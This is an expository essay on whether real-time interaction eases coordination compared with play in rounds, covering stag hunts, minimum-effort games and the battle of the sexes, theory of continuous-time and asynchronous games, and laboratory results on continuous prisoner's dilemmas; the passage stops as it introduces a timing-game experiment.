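# Does continuous-time interaction make coordination easier than play in rounds?

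## Coordination games and what changes when they are played in real time

In a coordination game, people do well only if their choices fit together, and there is more than one way for them to fit. In the standard example, drivers are equally safe whether everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, but they risk colliding if some keep left and others keep right. Economists and psychologists use these games to study how conventions arise, why teams get stuck in poor arrangements, and how two people who want different things settle on an outcome without talking.

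Most laboratory experiments on these games run in rounds. Everyone chooses without seeing what the others are choosing, the result appears on the screen, and the next round begins. In ordinary life, people can often adjust to each other as they act, as when two people on a collision course in a busy market watch each other and step aside. A smaller body of experiments studies this kind of interaction in continuous time, where players see each other's current choices and can change their own at any moment. This plainly makes coordination easier in some games, but in others the gain is small or absent.

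### Four games

A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as going to the ballet. A mixed strategy is a random choice with fixed probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Coordination games have several Nash equilibria, and standard theory gives little help in choosing among them. As Crawford (1991) points out in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, the usual refinements of Nash's idea test whether an equilibrium would hold once everyone expected it, and in a coordination game more than one would. So even players who know every payoff are unsure what the others will do, which game theorists call strategic uncertainty.

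The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all work together, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Zhao (2021), in *Essays on Bimatrix Games in the Laboratory*, used the following payoffs in one version. When a cell in this or later tables holds two payoffs, the first goes to the player who chooses the row.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 450, 450 | 0, 400 |
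| **Hare** | 400, 0 | 200, 200 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning that it is the best one for everyone. But a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing, so stag is the better bet only for someone at least 80% sure that the partner will hunt stag too. A player who puts that chance at one half expects 225 from stag and 300 from hare, which makes hare the risk-dominant equilibrium. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player hunts stag with probability 0.8, but hardly anyone plays it. Zhao ran two further versions with the same 80% threshold. Compared with the original game, a player who makes the worse choice loses 0.6 times as much in one version and twice as much in the other.

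The minimum-effort game extends the same problem to a group and to more than two choices. Each member picks an effort from 1 to 7, and everyone's earnings depend on the lowest effort in the group. In the best-known version, by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, a player earns 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's minimum, less 10 cents for each unit of the player's own effort. For the odd-numbered efforts, that gives these earnings in cents:

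| Own effort | Group's lowest is 1 | Lowest is 3 | Lowest is 5 | Lowest is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 70 | – | – | – |
| **3** | 50 | 90 | – | – |
| **5** | 30 | 70 | 110 | – |
| **7** | 10 | 50 | 90 | 130 |

If everyone chooses the same effort, no player can gain by changing effort alone. Going one step higher costs the player 10 cents and leaves the minimum unchanged. Going one step lower saves 10 cents but loses 20, because the minimum falls. There are therefore seven pure equilibria, one for each level of effort, paying each player from 70 cents at effort 1 to 130 cents at effort 7. Effort 1 is the worst of these equilibria for the players, but it pays 70 cents whatever anyone else does.

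In neither of these games do the players disagree about which equilibrium is best. In the battle of the sexes they do. A wife and husband want to spend the evening together, but she prefers the ballet and he prefers football. Lau and Mui (2005), in *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*, write the game with a high payoff *h* and a low payoff *l*, both above zero:

| | Husband: ballet | Husband: football |
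|---|---|---|
| **Wife: ballet** | *h*, *l* | 0, 0 |
| **Wife: football** | 0, 0 | *l*, *h* |

There are two pure equilibria, and each player prefers a different one. Lau and Mui call the ratio *h*/*l* the degree of conflict. In Zhao's experiments, *h* was always 400 and *l* was 280, 160 or 40, so the player who accepted the other's preferred equilibrium earned 70%, 40% or 10% as much as the other.

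In *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, Hawkins and Goldstone (2016) reversed this story and called the result the Battle of the Exes. Two former partners take their coffee breaks at the same time in a town with two coffee shops. The better shop is worth *a* and the worse one *b*, but if the former partners meet, neither enjoys the break at all.

| | Better shop | Worse shop |
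|---|---|---|
| **Better shop** | 0, 0 | *a*, *b* |
| **Worse shop** | *b*, *a* | 0, 0 |

This game has the same payoffs as the battle of the sexes when the couple's choices are renamed, as Lau and Mui do, to Tough (insist on the favourite) and Soft (give way). Still, the labels can matter. Crawford compares two drivers who meet head-on with two who meet at a crossing. The drivers who meet head-on can both follow the rule "keep left", but the drivers at the crossing crash if both follow the rule "go". The exes are like the drivers at the crossing because they have to do different things, and nothing in the game determines which of them should do what.

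### The cost of guessing

Suppose the exes meet this problem once, cannot talk, and have no way of telling their roles apart. The two pure equilibria are then no use to them, and the natural prediction is the mixed one. Let *p* be the probability that one of them goes to the better shop. The other earns *a*(1 − *p*) on average by going there too, and *bp* by going to the worse shop. A player is willing to leave the choice to chance only if the two are equal:

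*a*(1 − *p*) = *bp*, which gives *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Hawkins and Goldstone paid 4 cents for the better shop and 1 cent for the worse one in one condition, and 2 cents and 1 cent in another. With 4 and 1, each player heads for the better shop with probability 0.8. They collide there on 64% of breaks and at the worse shop on another 4%, so 68% of breaks end in a collision. The pair earns 5 cents in total on a break without a collision and nothing otherwise, so on average they earn 32% of the maximum.

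| Payoffs | Chance of choosing the better shop | Collisions | Average earnings each | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 0.80 | 68% | 0.80 | 32% |
| 2 and 1 | 0.67 | 56% | 0.67 | 44% |

Efficiency here means the share of the possible total that the players earn. These figures are low. In the 4-and-1 game each player averages 0.8 of a cent, less than the 1 cent the loser gets in either pure equilibrium. Each would do better by settling for the worse shop, provided the other did not do the same. Two people tossing fair coins would collide only half the time, and the collision rate in the mixed equilibrium rises further above half as the better shop becomes more valuable relative to the worse one. People do not do much better when they play only once. Romero and Zhang (2018), in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, cite one-shot battle of the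 sexes experiments in which as many as 60% of pairs failed to coordinate.

When the game is repeated, the exes can coordinate in two ways that are both fair and efficient. They can take turns, also called alternation, by swapping the better shop from one day to the next. Or they can follow a public signal. Suppose the shops are carts, and chance decides each morning which cart stands on the north side of the square and which on the south. If one ex always goes north and the other always goes south, they never meet, and over time each gets the good coffee on half the days. A traffic light is such a signal for Crawford's drivers at the crossing. Either way, the exes average 2.5 cents each in the 4-and-1 game, about three times what they earn by guessing.

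Lau and Mui worked out how two players might start taking turns without communicating. Both choose at random until one happens to play Tough and the other Soft. From then on, each copies the other's previous move, which produces perfect alternation. If either breaks the pattern, both permanently return to choosing at random as they would in a one-shot game. The prospect of taking turns makes players less likely to choose Tough even before alternation begins, because losing one round matters less to a player who will win the next. With a payoff ratio of 4 and players who value the next round at 99% of the present one, Lau and Mui's formula puts the chance of playing Tough at about 0.57, compared with 0.8 in a one-shot game. The pair then needs about two rounds on average to start alternating, compared with about three at the one-shot odds. Lau and Mui also show that swapping every round beats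 any pattern with longer turns, because quicker swaps leave the players less to fight over.

### From rounds to continuous time

Writers often call play in rounds "turn-based". In coordination experiments, this nearly always means that both players choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choice for that round. The term can mislead because it suggests that one player moves and the other replies, as in chess. It is also unrelated to turn-taking, in which players alternate in getting the better outcome and which can appear in rounds or in continuous time.

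When an experimenter replaces rounds with continuous time, several things usually change together:

- Players see each other's current choice. In the stag hunt this goes to the heart of the matter, because doubt about the partner is the only reason to hunt hare.
- Players can take a choice back. Someone who tries stag alone in a game of rounds has lost that round. In continuous time the same person can be back on hare in about the time it takes to notice. Zhao expects this to make people readier to try the risky action, and to hold it for a while so that a partner can follow.
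- They can move at different moments. Two exes who both dodge at the same instant collide again at the other shop. If one is a little quicker, the collision is over as soon as that one moves and the other stays put.
- Earnings may build up moment by moment, at a rate set by the players' current choices (a flow payoff), instead of depending on where they stand when the round closes (an end-of-round payoff). With flow payoffs a three-second collision in a one-minute game costs 5% of the minute's earnings. If only the final position counts, the same collision costs nothing when it ends in time and everything when it does not.
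- Players lose the shared clock. A round tells both of them when a turn begins and how long it lasts, so a pair that wants to alternate has only to settle who goes first. Without rounds they must also settle how long each stays on top and when exactly to switch. A switch has a price as well. One player moves, the other needs time to respond, and with flow payoffs both earn nothing in between.

The first three changes should help coordination. The last could hurt it, especially in games where the good outcome is a pattern over time rather than a steady state. *Taking Turns in Continuous Time* (Zhao, 2021), a journal article that grew out of one of the dissertation's chapters, provides some direct evidence. Zhao added a discrete signal to a continuous battle of the sexes, and pairs coordinated and alternated far better with it, even though it had no bearing on payoffs. This improvement is hard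 to explain unless the pairs had lacked a shared clock.

Experiments labelled "real-time" differ in what they change. Hawkins and Goldstone let players steer towards a shop and change course on the way, but kept separate rounds and paid only at the end of each. Zhao's continuous battle of the sexes had flow payoffs and no rounds within a game. A difference between their results could be due to the timing of payoffs, the use of rounds, or something else in the design, and simply comparing "continuous" with "discrete" play cannot show which.

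### What people do in rounds

How much continuous time can improve coordination depends on how well people coordinate in rounds, which differs greatly from game to game. Coordination fails most reliably in minimum-effort games with large groups. Van Huyck and colleagues tested groups of 14 to 16 people, who learned only the group's minimum effort after each round. First choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% of the players had reached the lowest effort. The players did understand the game, because when the experimenters made effort free, 84% chose the highest level at once and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. When effort cost money again, the groups returned to the lowest level even faster than before.

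Crawford attributes the collapse to strategic uncertainty, and the payoff table shows how strongly this depends on group size. If a player expects each of the others to choose either effort 7 or effort 1, then 7 is the better bet when the chance that all of them choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, the player needs to be just over 50% sure of that person, but with fifteen others choosing independently, the player needs to be about 95% sure of each. Pairs did behave quite differently. Among people who kept the same partner, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds, while those who met a new partner each round showed no clear trend.

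According to Devetag and Ortmann's survey *When and Why?* (2006), other laboratories have reproduced the collapse with groups as small as six. But the survey also lists many changes that prevent or soften it, including smaller groups, fixed partners, a lower cost of effort, more rounds at lower stakes and a chance to send messages beforehand. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. The list is convincing, but the conclusion about the world outside rests mostly on the argument that real situations tend to include these features, and they concede that a survey of this kind can hardly settle the matter. The list does suggest that part of the benefit of continuous time might be available without it. Players also risk little by experimenting when there are many short rounds at low stakes, so a comparison with only ten rounds may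 overstate the advantage of real-time play.

Pairs who play the battle of the sexes repeatedly start from a much better position. Luce and Raiffa guessed in 1957 that such players would settle into alternation after "some preliminary jockeying", and many do. Romero and Zhang cite one experiment in which turn-taking appeared in more than 80% of the repeated games. In *Learning to Alternate*, Arifovic and Ledyard (2018) describe two common outcomes. Some pairs alternate, while others quickly settle on one equilibrium and stay there, so the same player earns more every round. The proportions vary a good deal with the payoffs and what the players know about each other's earnings.

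It is not obvious why people alternate. Arifovic and Ledyard note that the standard models of learning, in which players drift towards choices that earned well or would have done, settle on a single equilibrium and never produce alternation. For players who knew both sides' payoffs, their own model matched behaviour only after they let some of its simulated players start out with the idea of taking turns. This is consistent with the idea that people already know about turn-taking, from childhood games or sharing chores, and use the rounds to communicate it to a partner. Alternation works best when equal turns also give equal earnings. When Romero and Zhang made one of the two equilibria worth more in total than the other, equal turns no longer gave equal earnings, and pairs coordinated in fewer than half the cases.

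## What theory predicts when players can respond at once

Around 1990, theorists concluded that continuous play differs from play in many short rounds, and that the ordinary theory of repeated games therefore does not fully cover it. Players who can respond at once, they argued, may sustain outcomes that exact reasoning rules out in rounds, however short the rounds are. Their best-known results concern cooperation, though, and only part of the reasoning carries over to coordination.

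### There is no next moment

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, which is not a coordination game because it has only one equilibrium. This is one of the versions that Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, used:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 0, 14 |
| **Defect** | 14, 0 | 4, 4 |

Defecting pays 4 more whatever the other player does, so both defect and earn 4 each when they could have earned 10. Playing a known number of rounds does not help. In the last round there is no later play to affect, so both defect. Nothing they do in the second-last round can then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument is called backward induction, and it holds however many rounds there are, as long as the number is known.

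In continuous time the argument cannot start, because there are infinitely many instants between any instant and the end of the game, so no moment is second-last. For the same reason, it is hard to define a strategy. In rounds, a strategy specifies what a player does next, given what has happened so far. Stinchcombe (2013), in *Continuous Time Game Theory*, gives the example of a lone player who starts at 0 and follows the rule "play the highest number I have played so far". Playing 0 for ever fits the rule. So does playing 0 up to and including the ten-second mark and 1 after it, because there is no first instant of playing 1, and at every instant after the mark the player has already played 1.

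Other rules fit no course of play. *Strategies in Stochastic Continuous-Time Games* (Kamada and Rao, 2023) gives an example in which each player acts at any of the times 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on if nobody has acted before. This sequence has no earliest time, so whenever a player acts, the rule already required it at an earlier time. A theory of continuous-time games therefore has to limit players' strategies, and its predictions depend on the limits it sets.

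### Fine grids, inertia and small gains

Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, treat continuous time as "discrete time, but with a grid that is infinitely fine". They allow only strategies whose outcomes approach a single limit as the grid gets finer, and they take that limit as the outcome of the continuous game. This requires capping the number of times each player may switch. Kamada and Rao point out that it also prevents players from responding differently to two histories with the same moves at almost the same times.

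Every equilibrium of the continuous game then has a counterpart on a fine enough grid, but the counterpart may be only a near-equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. Cooperation can be an equilibrium in continuous time because its counterpart on the grid only has to meet this weaker standard. For games like the prisoner's dilemma, Simon and Stinchcombe also repeatedly discard any strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The only outcome left is cooperation from start to finish.

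Bergin and MacLeod (1993), in *Continuous Time Repeated Games*, avoid the paradoxes by assuming inertia, which means that after any history players keep doing what they are doing for some interval, perhaps a very short one. Friedman and Oprea describe the method as finding near-equilibria of the game with this delay and then letting the delay shrink to zero. The result is a folk theorem, which says that players can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them at least as much as they could secure against a hostile opponent. In the dilemma above that minimum is 4 points, so both permanent cooperation and permanent defection qualify.

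Roy Radner had shown in 1986, for ordinary rounds, why such small gains matter so much. Suppose the dilemma lasts 60 rounds and a player plans to cooperate until the last one, unless the other defects first. If the other does defect first, the player scores 0 for one round and has missed the chance to defect a round earlier. Compared with the best possible plan, the player loses at most 8 points. A player who instead defects from halfway, against a partner who would have cooperated to the end, earns 430 points instead of a possible 604. So waiting is close to the best plan whatever the partner intends, while defecting early can lose many points. The maximum loss from waiting stays at 8 points however many rounds there are, so if the same minute is divided into more and shorter rounds, that loss becomes a negligible share of the total.

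| Approach | What does the work | Prediction for a dilemma of known length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rounds | Players take every gain, however small | Defection throughout |
| Radner | Players overlook very small gains | Cooperation can last until near the end |
| Simon and Stinchcombe | Ever finer grids, and no dominated strategies | Cooperation throughout |
| Bergin and MacLeod | A brief delay before any change, and near-equilibria | Almost anything from defection to cooperation |

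If players overlook small gains, cooperation becomes possible but not certain. In Stinchcombe's version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players always defect in an exact equilibrium, even when the steps are infinitely short. If they ignore gains as small as a single step can bring, every feasible outcome that leaves neither player worse off than mutual defection becomes a near-equilibrium. Predicting full cooperation specifically also requires discarding dominated strategies. Friedman and Oprea designed their experiment with these rival predictions in mind.

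### Moving one at a time

Coordination games pose a different problem. In a stag hunt, players don't need the threat of punishment to keep hunting stag, because a player whose partner hunts stag wants to hunt stag too. But hunting hare is also an equilibrium, and a folk theorem doesn't rule it out. Neither does repeating the game in rounds, because if everyone expects everyone else to hunt hare in every round, no single player can gain by doing anything else.

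Lagunoff and Matsui (1996), in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, trace this to the assumption that everyone moves at the same time. They study games in which only one player can move at a time, while the other's last choice stays in force. For example, one player might move in odd periods and the other in even periods. Their main result covers pure coordination games, where all players have identical payoffs. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. In ordinary rounds, equilibrium earnings can average anywhere from 2/3 to 2. If the players move one at a time and are patient enough, they choose A from the start, and only average earnings close to 2 are possible in equilibrium.

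The proof has two steps. First, once both players are at A, neither leaves. A player would leave only if threatened with something worse for staying. Because payoffs are identical, carrying out that threat would hurt the punisher just as much, so the punisher would act only if threatened with a still worse punishment, and so on. Each threat would have to be worse than the one before by at least a fixed amount, which is impossible because payoffs cannot fall forever. Second, a patient player will accept a brief loss to switch to A, knowing that the other will follow at the next opportunity.

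The result holds whether players alternate strictly or move at random times, as long as no two move at once. It also doesn't collapse if players sometimes do move together. Lagunoff and Matsui (1995) show in *An "Anti-Folk Theorem" for a Class of Asynchronously Repeated Games* that the range of possible earnings widens gradually as simultaneous moves become more likely.

The requirement of identical payoffs is a much more serious limit. The same working paper gives an example that resembles a stag hunt. Both players earn 100 at the better equilibrium and 10 at the worse one, but a player left alone at the better action loses 200 while the other earns 50. If each expects the other to abandon the better equilibrium at the first opportunity, a player who stays earns 100 for a moment and then risks losing 200 until the next chance to move. A player who leaves first earns 50 for that time instead.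 When chances to move come quickly, leaving first is the better choice, so the expectation is self-fulfilling and the worse equilibrium survives.

Ambrus and Ishii (2015) later found, in *On Asynchronicity of Moves and Coordination*, when moving one at a time does lead to a single prediction. When players are very patient, it does so only if the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also risk-dominant. Laboratory stag hunts usually interest experimenters because they don't meet this condition. In all three of Zhao's versions, hare is the risk-dominant choice.

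Lagunoff and Matsui find that the effect of patience falls into three ranges in some games where the players agree on the best outcome but do not have identical payoffs. Very impatient players stay at whichever equilibrium they reach, and moderately patient ones always end up at the best. For very patient players, a folk theorem proved by Prajit Dutta in 1995 applies, and the whole range of outcomes is possible again. Patience here means how little a player discounts the wait until the next move. If that wait is a fraction of a second, almost everyone is very patient, so speed alone does not guarantee the best equilibrium.

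### Preparing for a deadline

A deadline gives a stronger result. *Asynchronicity and Coordination in Common and Opposing Interest Games* (Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues, 2014) analyses revision games, in which players prepare a choice, see what the other has prepared, and get chances to change their own at random moments. Only the choices that stand at the deadline count. Traders on some stock exchanges do something similar when they post and withdraw orders before the market opens. Revision games differ from talk beforehand because any prepared choice may turn out to be final. They also resemble Hawkins and Goldstone's experiment, where payoffs came at the end of each round.

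Suppose first that two players agree on which outcome is best. In one of the paper's examples, each player earns 2 if both choose the risky option, but a player who chooses it alone loses 10. The safe option pays 1 whatever the other player does. In a single simultaneous round, the risky option makes sense only for a player who is at least 92% sure the other will choose it too. In the revision game, both players almost certainly end up choosing it if the preparation phase is long enough.

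The proof uses a form of backward induction. Continuous time has no second-last moment, so the proof shows that if a claim holds from some moment onwards, it also holds for a short stretch before that moment, and then works back from the deadline. Near the deadline, players who have both prepared the better choice will not change it, because they might be unable to change back in time. The same is then true earlier on, so a player can prepare the better choice and wait for the other to follow. If the other gets one chance to change per second on average, the probability of getting none in five seconds is below 1%. The deadline also rules out an endless series of threats that could unsettle the players, and the result holds even when the better equilibrium is the riskier one.

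It does not extend easily to groups. A player who leads in a pair has only one person to wait for, but in a larger group a second player may prefer to back out before the third has come round. Calcagno and colleagues measure how far interests diverge by a number *K*. It equals 1 when all payoffs are identical, and 2 when an outcome can cost one player twice as much as another, as a share of the most each could lose. If all *n* players can revise equally often, their guarantee requires

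*K* < (*n* − 1)/(*n* − 2).

*K* must be below 2 for three people and below about 1.08 for fifteen, but pairs have no limit. In the minimum-effort game of van Huyck and colleagues, *K* is exactly 2, because whenever the group falls short of the top, a member at effort 7 loses twice as much as the member with the lowest effort. The guarantee therefore covers only pairs, although larger groups might still succeed.

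Anonymity also matters, because a player leads in order to influence a particular partner, and nobody can expect to do that in a large population of strangers. Calcagno and colleagues note that a related model with anonymous players selects the risk-dominant equilibrium instead.

If the players want different equilibria, the revision game usually still has one outcome, but it is unfair. Suppose the exes, with payoffs of 4 and 1, have both prepared to go to the better shop. Either could switch to the worse shop and be fairly sure of getting 1, or hold out and hope that the other gets a chance to revise first and gives way. If each gets one chance a second on average, holding out is worth more than 1 until about a quarter of a second before the deadline. If one of them can revise twice as often, the quicker one should give up 0.23 seconds before the deadline and the slower one 0.14 seconds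 before. Earlier in the game, the quicker player can foresee having to give up first and gives way at once, so the slower player gets the good coffee.

Being slow is an advantage here because it commits a player to an earlier choice. A player who suffers less from a collision, or cares more about getting their preferred equilibrium, has a similar advantage. But when both players have the same payoffs and speed, neither can hold out longer, and the revision game again has several equilibria. Most battle of the sexes experiments are symmetric in this way, as is the Battle of the Exes.

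### Leading the way in a stag hunt

These models barely cover players who are already stuck at hare and deciding whether to switch to stag first. To see what continuous time changes for them, suppose two players each earn 400 a second while both hunt hare and would each earn 450 if both hunted stag, as in one of Zhao's payoff tables. Whoever switches first earns nothing until the other follows.

If the other player takes one second to follow, the leader gives up 400. The leader then earns 50 a second more than before and breaks even after 8 further seconds. If the players move in six-second rounds, the leader gives up a whole round's earnings of 2,400 and needs 48 further seconds to earn them back.

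| In a game of 60 seconds | One-second lag | Six-second rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of leading | 400 | 2,400 |
| Time needed to break even after the other follows | 8 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Latest start at which the leader can break even | 51 seconds in | 6 seconds in |
| Chance of being followed that justifies leading at the start | 14% | 89% |

The last line shows the effect most clearly. It assumes that a leader whom nobody follows goes back to hare after one lag or one round. In six-second rounds, a player should lead only if almost certain that the other will follow, but with a one-second lag, leading is worth trying even if the other probably won't follow. The partner also has good reason to follow, because switching from hare to stag while the leader hunts stag immediately raises the partner's earnings from 350 to 450 a second.

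Most of this advantage comes from the shorter lag. Players would lose just as little by leading in one-second rounds, provided they could keep up. Even if players lose very little by leading, the hare equilibrium remains in theory, because neither player will lead if both are sure that the other won't follow.

### The price of a swap

Players in a battle of the sexes have to coordinate once before they can start taking turns. Crawford and Haller studied this first step in 1990 for players with identical interests and no way to agree beforehand on who does what. Their players choose at random until their choices fit, then use the successful combination as a precedent. Lau and Mui adapted the idea to players with opposed interests, who start alternating after their first success.

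Continuous time should speed up this search. A pair that needs two attempts on average takes 12 seconds in six-second rounds, but about 2 seconds in continuous time if each attempt takes one second. Zhao adds that two players with different reaction times may not need to search at all, because the faster one can adjust to the slower. The faster player would then be the one who gives way.

After that, play in rounds has the advantage. Players in rounds can both change their choices between rounds, so they swap places without losing anything. In continuous time, the pair loses earnings during the reaction lag at every swap. If the lag is one second and the pair holds each position for six seconds, it loses one second in seven, or about 14% of its possible earnings. It would lose 25% with three-second turns and about 6% with fifteen-second turns.

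Lau and Mui's result that players do best to swap every round no longer holds when every swap reduces the pair's combined earnings. The pair then loses least by swapping rarely, and in a one-minute game a single swap at half-time reduces earnings by less than 2%. But one player has to accept the worse position for half a minute, trusting the other to give up the better one. If they never swap, the pair loses nothing, although one player earns much less than the other.

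Without rounds, no turn length stands out as the obvious choice. Five seconds is as good as six or seven, so two players who are willing to share will still collide if they have different lengths in mind. One might mistake the other's longer turn for a refusal to share.

### Who gives way

Fast responses deter defection in a dilemma because they leave a defector little time to profit. If the payoffs in the game at the start of this section are earned per second, a defector gains 4 extra points a second until the partner reacts, then earns 6 fewer points a second than when both cooperated. With a one-second lag, the defector loses the whole gain less than a second after the partner reacts. The threat of retaliation is also credible, because a player facing a defector earns more by defecting too.

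Now suppose that one of the exes has had the better shop for a while and the other wants a turn. The challenger can press the claim only by going there and colliding with the holder. The holder then loses 4 a second and the challenger loses 1. Once they have collided, both are in the same position, since each can get 1 by leaving, or 4 if the other leaves. Each should therefore do the opposite of what they expect the other to do. Quick reactions let both see the dispute at once, but neither can tell from this whether the other will leave.

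Radner's argument doesn't help here either. In the dilemma, waiting to defect is nearly the best plan against any partner, but the exes have no such plan. Insisting on the better shop earns nothing if the other never leaves, and giving way earns 3 a second less than staying would if the other was about to leave. The folk theorem does not narrow the outcome to one, since it allows fair turns that bring each about 2.5 a second, a permanent split of 4 and 1, and endless guessing at 0.8 each. If the two have the same payoffs and react equally fast, they need something else to tell them apart, such as who reached the better shop first or who had it yesterday.

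## Where the expectation comes from: social dilemmas and timing games

Much of the optimism about real-time play comes from games that are not coordination games. In the prisoner's dilemma, strangers who almost always defected in a single round cooperated for most of a minute once they could watch each other and respond. Follow-up work traced this cooperation to how quickly players could respond, and experiments with groups of four found much less of it.

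### A minute of cooperation

Friedman and Oprea paired students for 60-second games, with a new anonymous partner each time. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked, and the screen updated within 50 milliseconds. Earnings built up continuously at a rate set by both players' current choices. The computer picked the starting choices at random. In other sessions, the minute was either a single round or eight 7.5-second subperiods, and players saw their partner's choice only at the end of each round or subperiod. The game's length and possible earnings stayed the same, so the sessions differed only in how often players could see and respond to each other's choices.

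A full minute of mutual cooperation always earned each player 10 points, and a player who cooperated while the other defected got nothing. The other two payoffs varied across four versions of the dilemma. The table shows the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation from the thirteenth game on, when behaviour had settled.

| Payoff for defecting alone | Payoff if both defect | Continuous time | Eight subperiods | One round |
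|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93.1% | 75.0% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All four versions | | 89.3% | 25.0% | 0% |

The corresponding means were close to 80% in continuous time, about 30% with eight subperiods and zero in a single round. They differ from the medians because pairs varied so much. In continuous time, about two-thirds of pairs cooperated for more than 80% of the game. With eight subperiods, about a third of pairs cooperated for at least 75% of it, but even more never managed to cooperate at all. The payoffs also mattered far more with eight subperiods, where cooperation never became established if mutual defection paid 8.

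Three-quarters of the continuous games began with at least one player defecting. In 95% of these, the pair reached mutual cooperation, typically in under three seconds. One player switched, and the other followed about a second later. Most pairs then cooperated until the last few seconds, when one defected and the other quickly did the same. If a player defected earlier, the partner usually retaliated within about 0.6 seconds, and in 82% of these cases the defector was the first to return to cooperation. Moving first, whether to cooperate or to defect, rarely cost or earned a player more than one cent.

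Players might need truly continuous time for this, or they might only need to respond quickly. To find out, Friedman and Oprea ran three more sessions with payoffs of 18 and 4, dividing the minute into anything from 2 to 60 subperiods. They had already derived a prediction from Radner's idea that players overlook small losses. If *x* is the payoff for defecting alone, *y* the payoff when both defect, and *τ* the delay before a player can respond, as a share of the whole game, the median share of time in mutual cooperation should be

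1 − √2 · *xτ*/(10 − *y*).

With payoffs of 18 and 4, each extra second of delay should reduce cooperation by about 7 percentage points, until none is left at about 14 seconds.

| Subperiods in the minute | Length of each | Predicted cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 second | 93% |
| 30 | 2 seconds | 86% |
| 15 | 4 seconds | 72% |
| 8 | 7.5 seconds | 47% |
| 4 | 15 seconds | 0% |
| 2 | 30 seconds | 0% |

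The observed medians stayed close to this line. Cooperation never got started with two or four subperiods. It then rose almost linearly as the delay became shorter, and with 60 one-second subperiods it came close to the level in continuous time, so there was no jump between rounds and continuous time. The formula had underestimated cooperation by 16 points in the easiest of the earlier eight-subperiod games. It also assumes that players follow a narrow set of strategies, which Friedman and Oprea say they cannot fully justify. But the same people played all six versions, which makes the trend itself hard to dismiss.

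### When players don't know the end

When people play games of known length in rounds, they tend to learn to defect earlier as they gain experience. Dal Bó (2005) also found that, in short games, people cooperate less when they know which round will be the last. Both findings fit backward induction. *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) found the opposite in games where players could switch between cooperating and defecting about six times a second.

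Each player met 23 different partners. Players each earned 1 point a second when both cooperated and nothing when both defected. When only one defected, that player gained 2 points a second and the partner lost 2. Some games lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds. Others could end at any moment, with an average length of 20 or 60 seconds. The cooperation rates below count all the time a player spent cooperating, whatever the partner was doing.

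| Length of game | Ending | Mean cooperation | Median cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | Fixed | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| 60 seconds on average | Random | 66.9% | 84.8% |
| 20 seconds | Fixed | 63.3% | 79.2% |
| 20 seconds on average | Random | 52.3% | 47.0% |

The type of ending made no real difference in the long games, but in the short ones people cooperated more when they knew when the game would end. With experience, people also kept cooperating for longer. In the 60-second games, pairs that had cooperated broke off for good an average of 17.7 seconds before the end in the first six games, but only 7.1 seconds before it in the last five. Bigoni and colleagues conclude that continuous time differs in kind from play in rounds. But they took their benchmark for rounds from earlier studies, so some of the contrast could come from other differences in design.

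Their explanation is that people learn from experience which choices earn more points. In the short random games, a player who started by cooperating against a defector stopped after about 1.6 seconds, by which time the defector had gained about 3.2 points. Two cooperators need 3.2 seconds to earn that much each. Defecting against such a player therefore earned more than cooperating in any game shorter than 3.2 seconds, and about one in seven games should be that short when the ending is random and the average length is 20 seconds. When Bigoni and colleagues ran games of the same lengths but announced each length beforehand, mean cooperation rose from 52.3% to 57.1%. This increase is nearly half of the gap between the short random and short fixed games, so both the uncertainty and the very short games seem to have reduced cooperation.

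In this analysis, the dilemma also resembles a coordination game. Suppose each player either always defects or cooperates until the partner defects. Let *d* be a defector's earnings before the partner stops cooperating, averaged per second over the whole game.

| | Cooperate until the other defects | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate until the other defects** | 1, 1 | −*d*, *d* |
| **Always defect** | *d*, −*d* | 0, 0 |

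If *d* is below 1 and players consider only these two plans, the game has the structure of a stag hunt. A player who thinks the partner will cooperate with probability *q* expects *q* − (1 − *q*)*d* from cooperating and *qd* from defecting, so cooperating is better whenever *q* is greater than *d*. From the reaction times they observed, Bigoni and colleagues estimated *d* at 0.06 in the long fixed games, 0.14 in the short fixed games, 0.21 in the long random games and 0.48 in the short random games. A player therefore needed to be only 6% sure that the partner would cooperate in the long fixed games, but 48% sure in the short random games. Fast reactions made doubt about the partner much less important, though they did not remove it. Bigoni and colleagues similarly argue that when people can react quickly, the temptation to defect becomes minor and the main obstacle is settling on the cooperative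 equilibrium.

### Stopping the clock

People take time to react, so these experiments could not directly test theories in which players respond instantly. Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, were able to test them by stopping the game clock. In their timing game, two players each decide when to enter a market. Up to a point, both gain by waiting together, but each also gains by entering first and loses by entering second.

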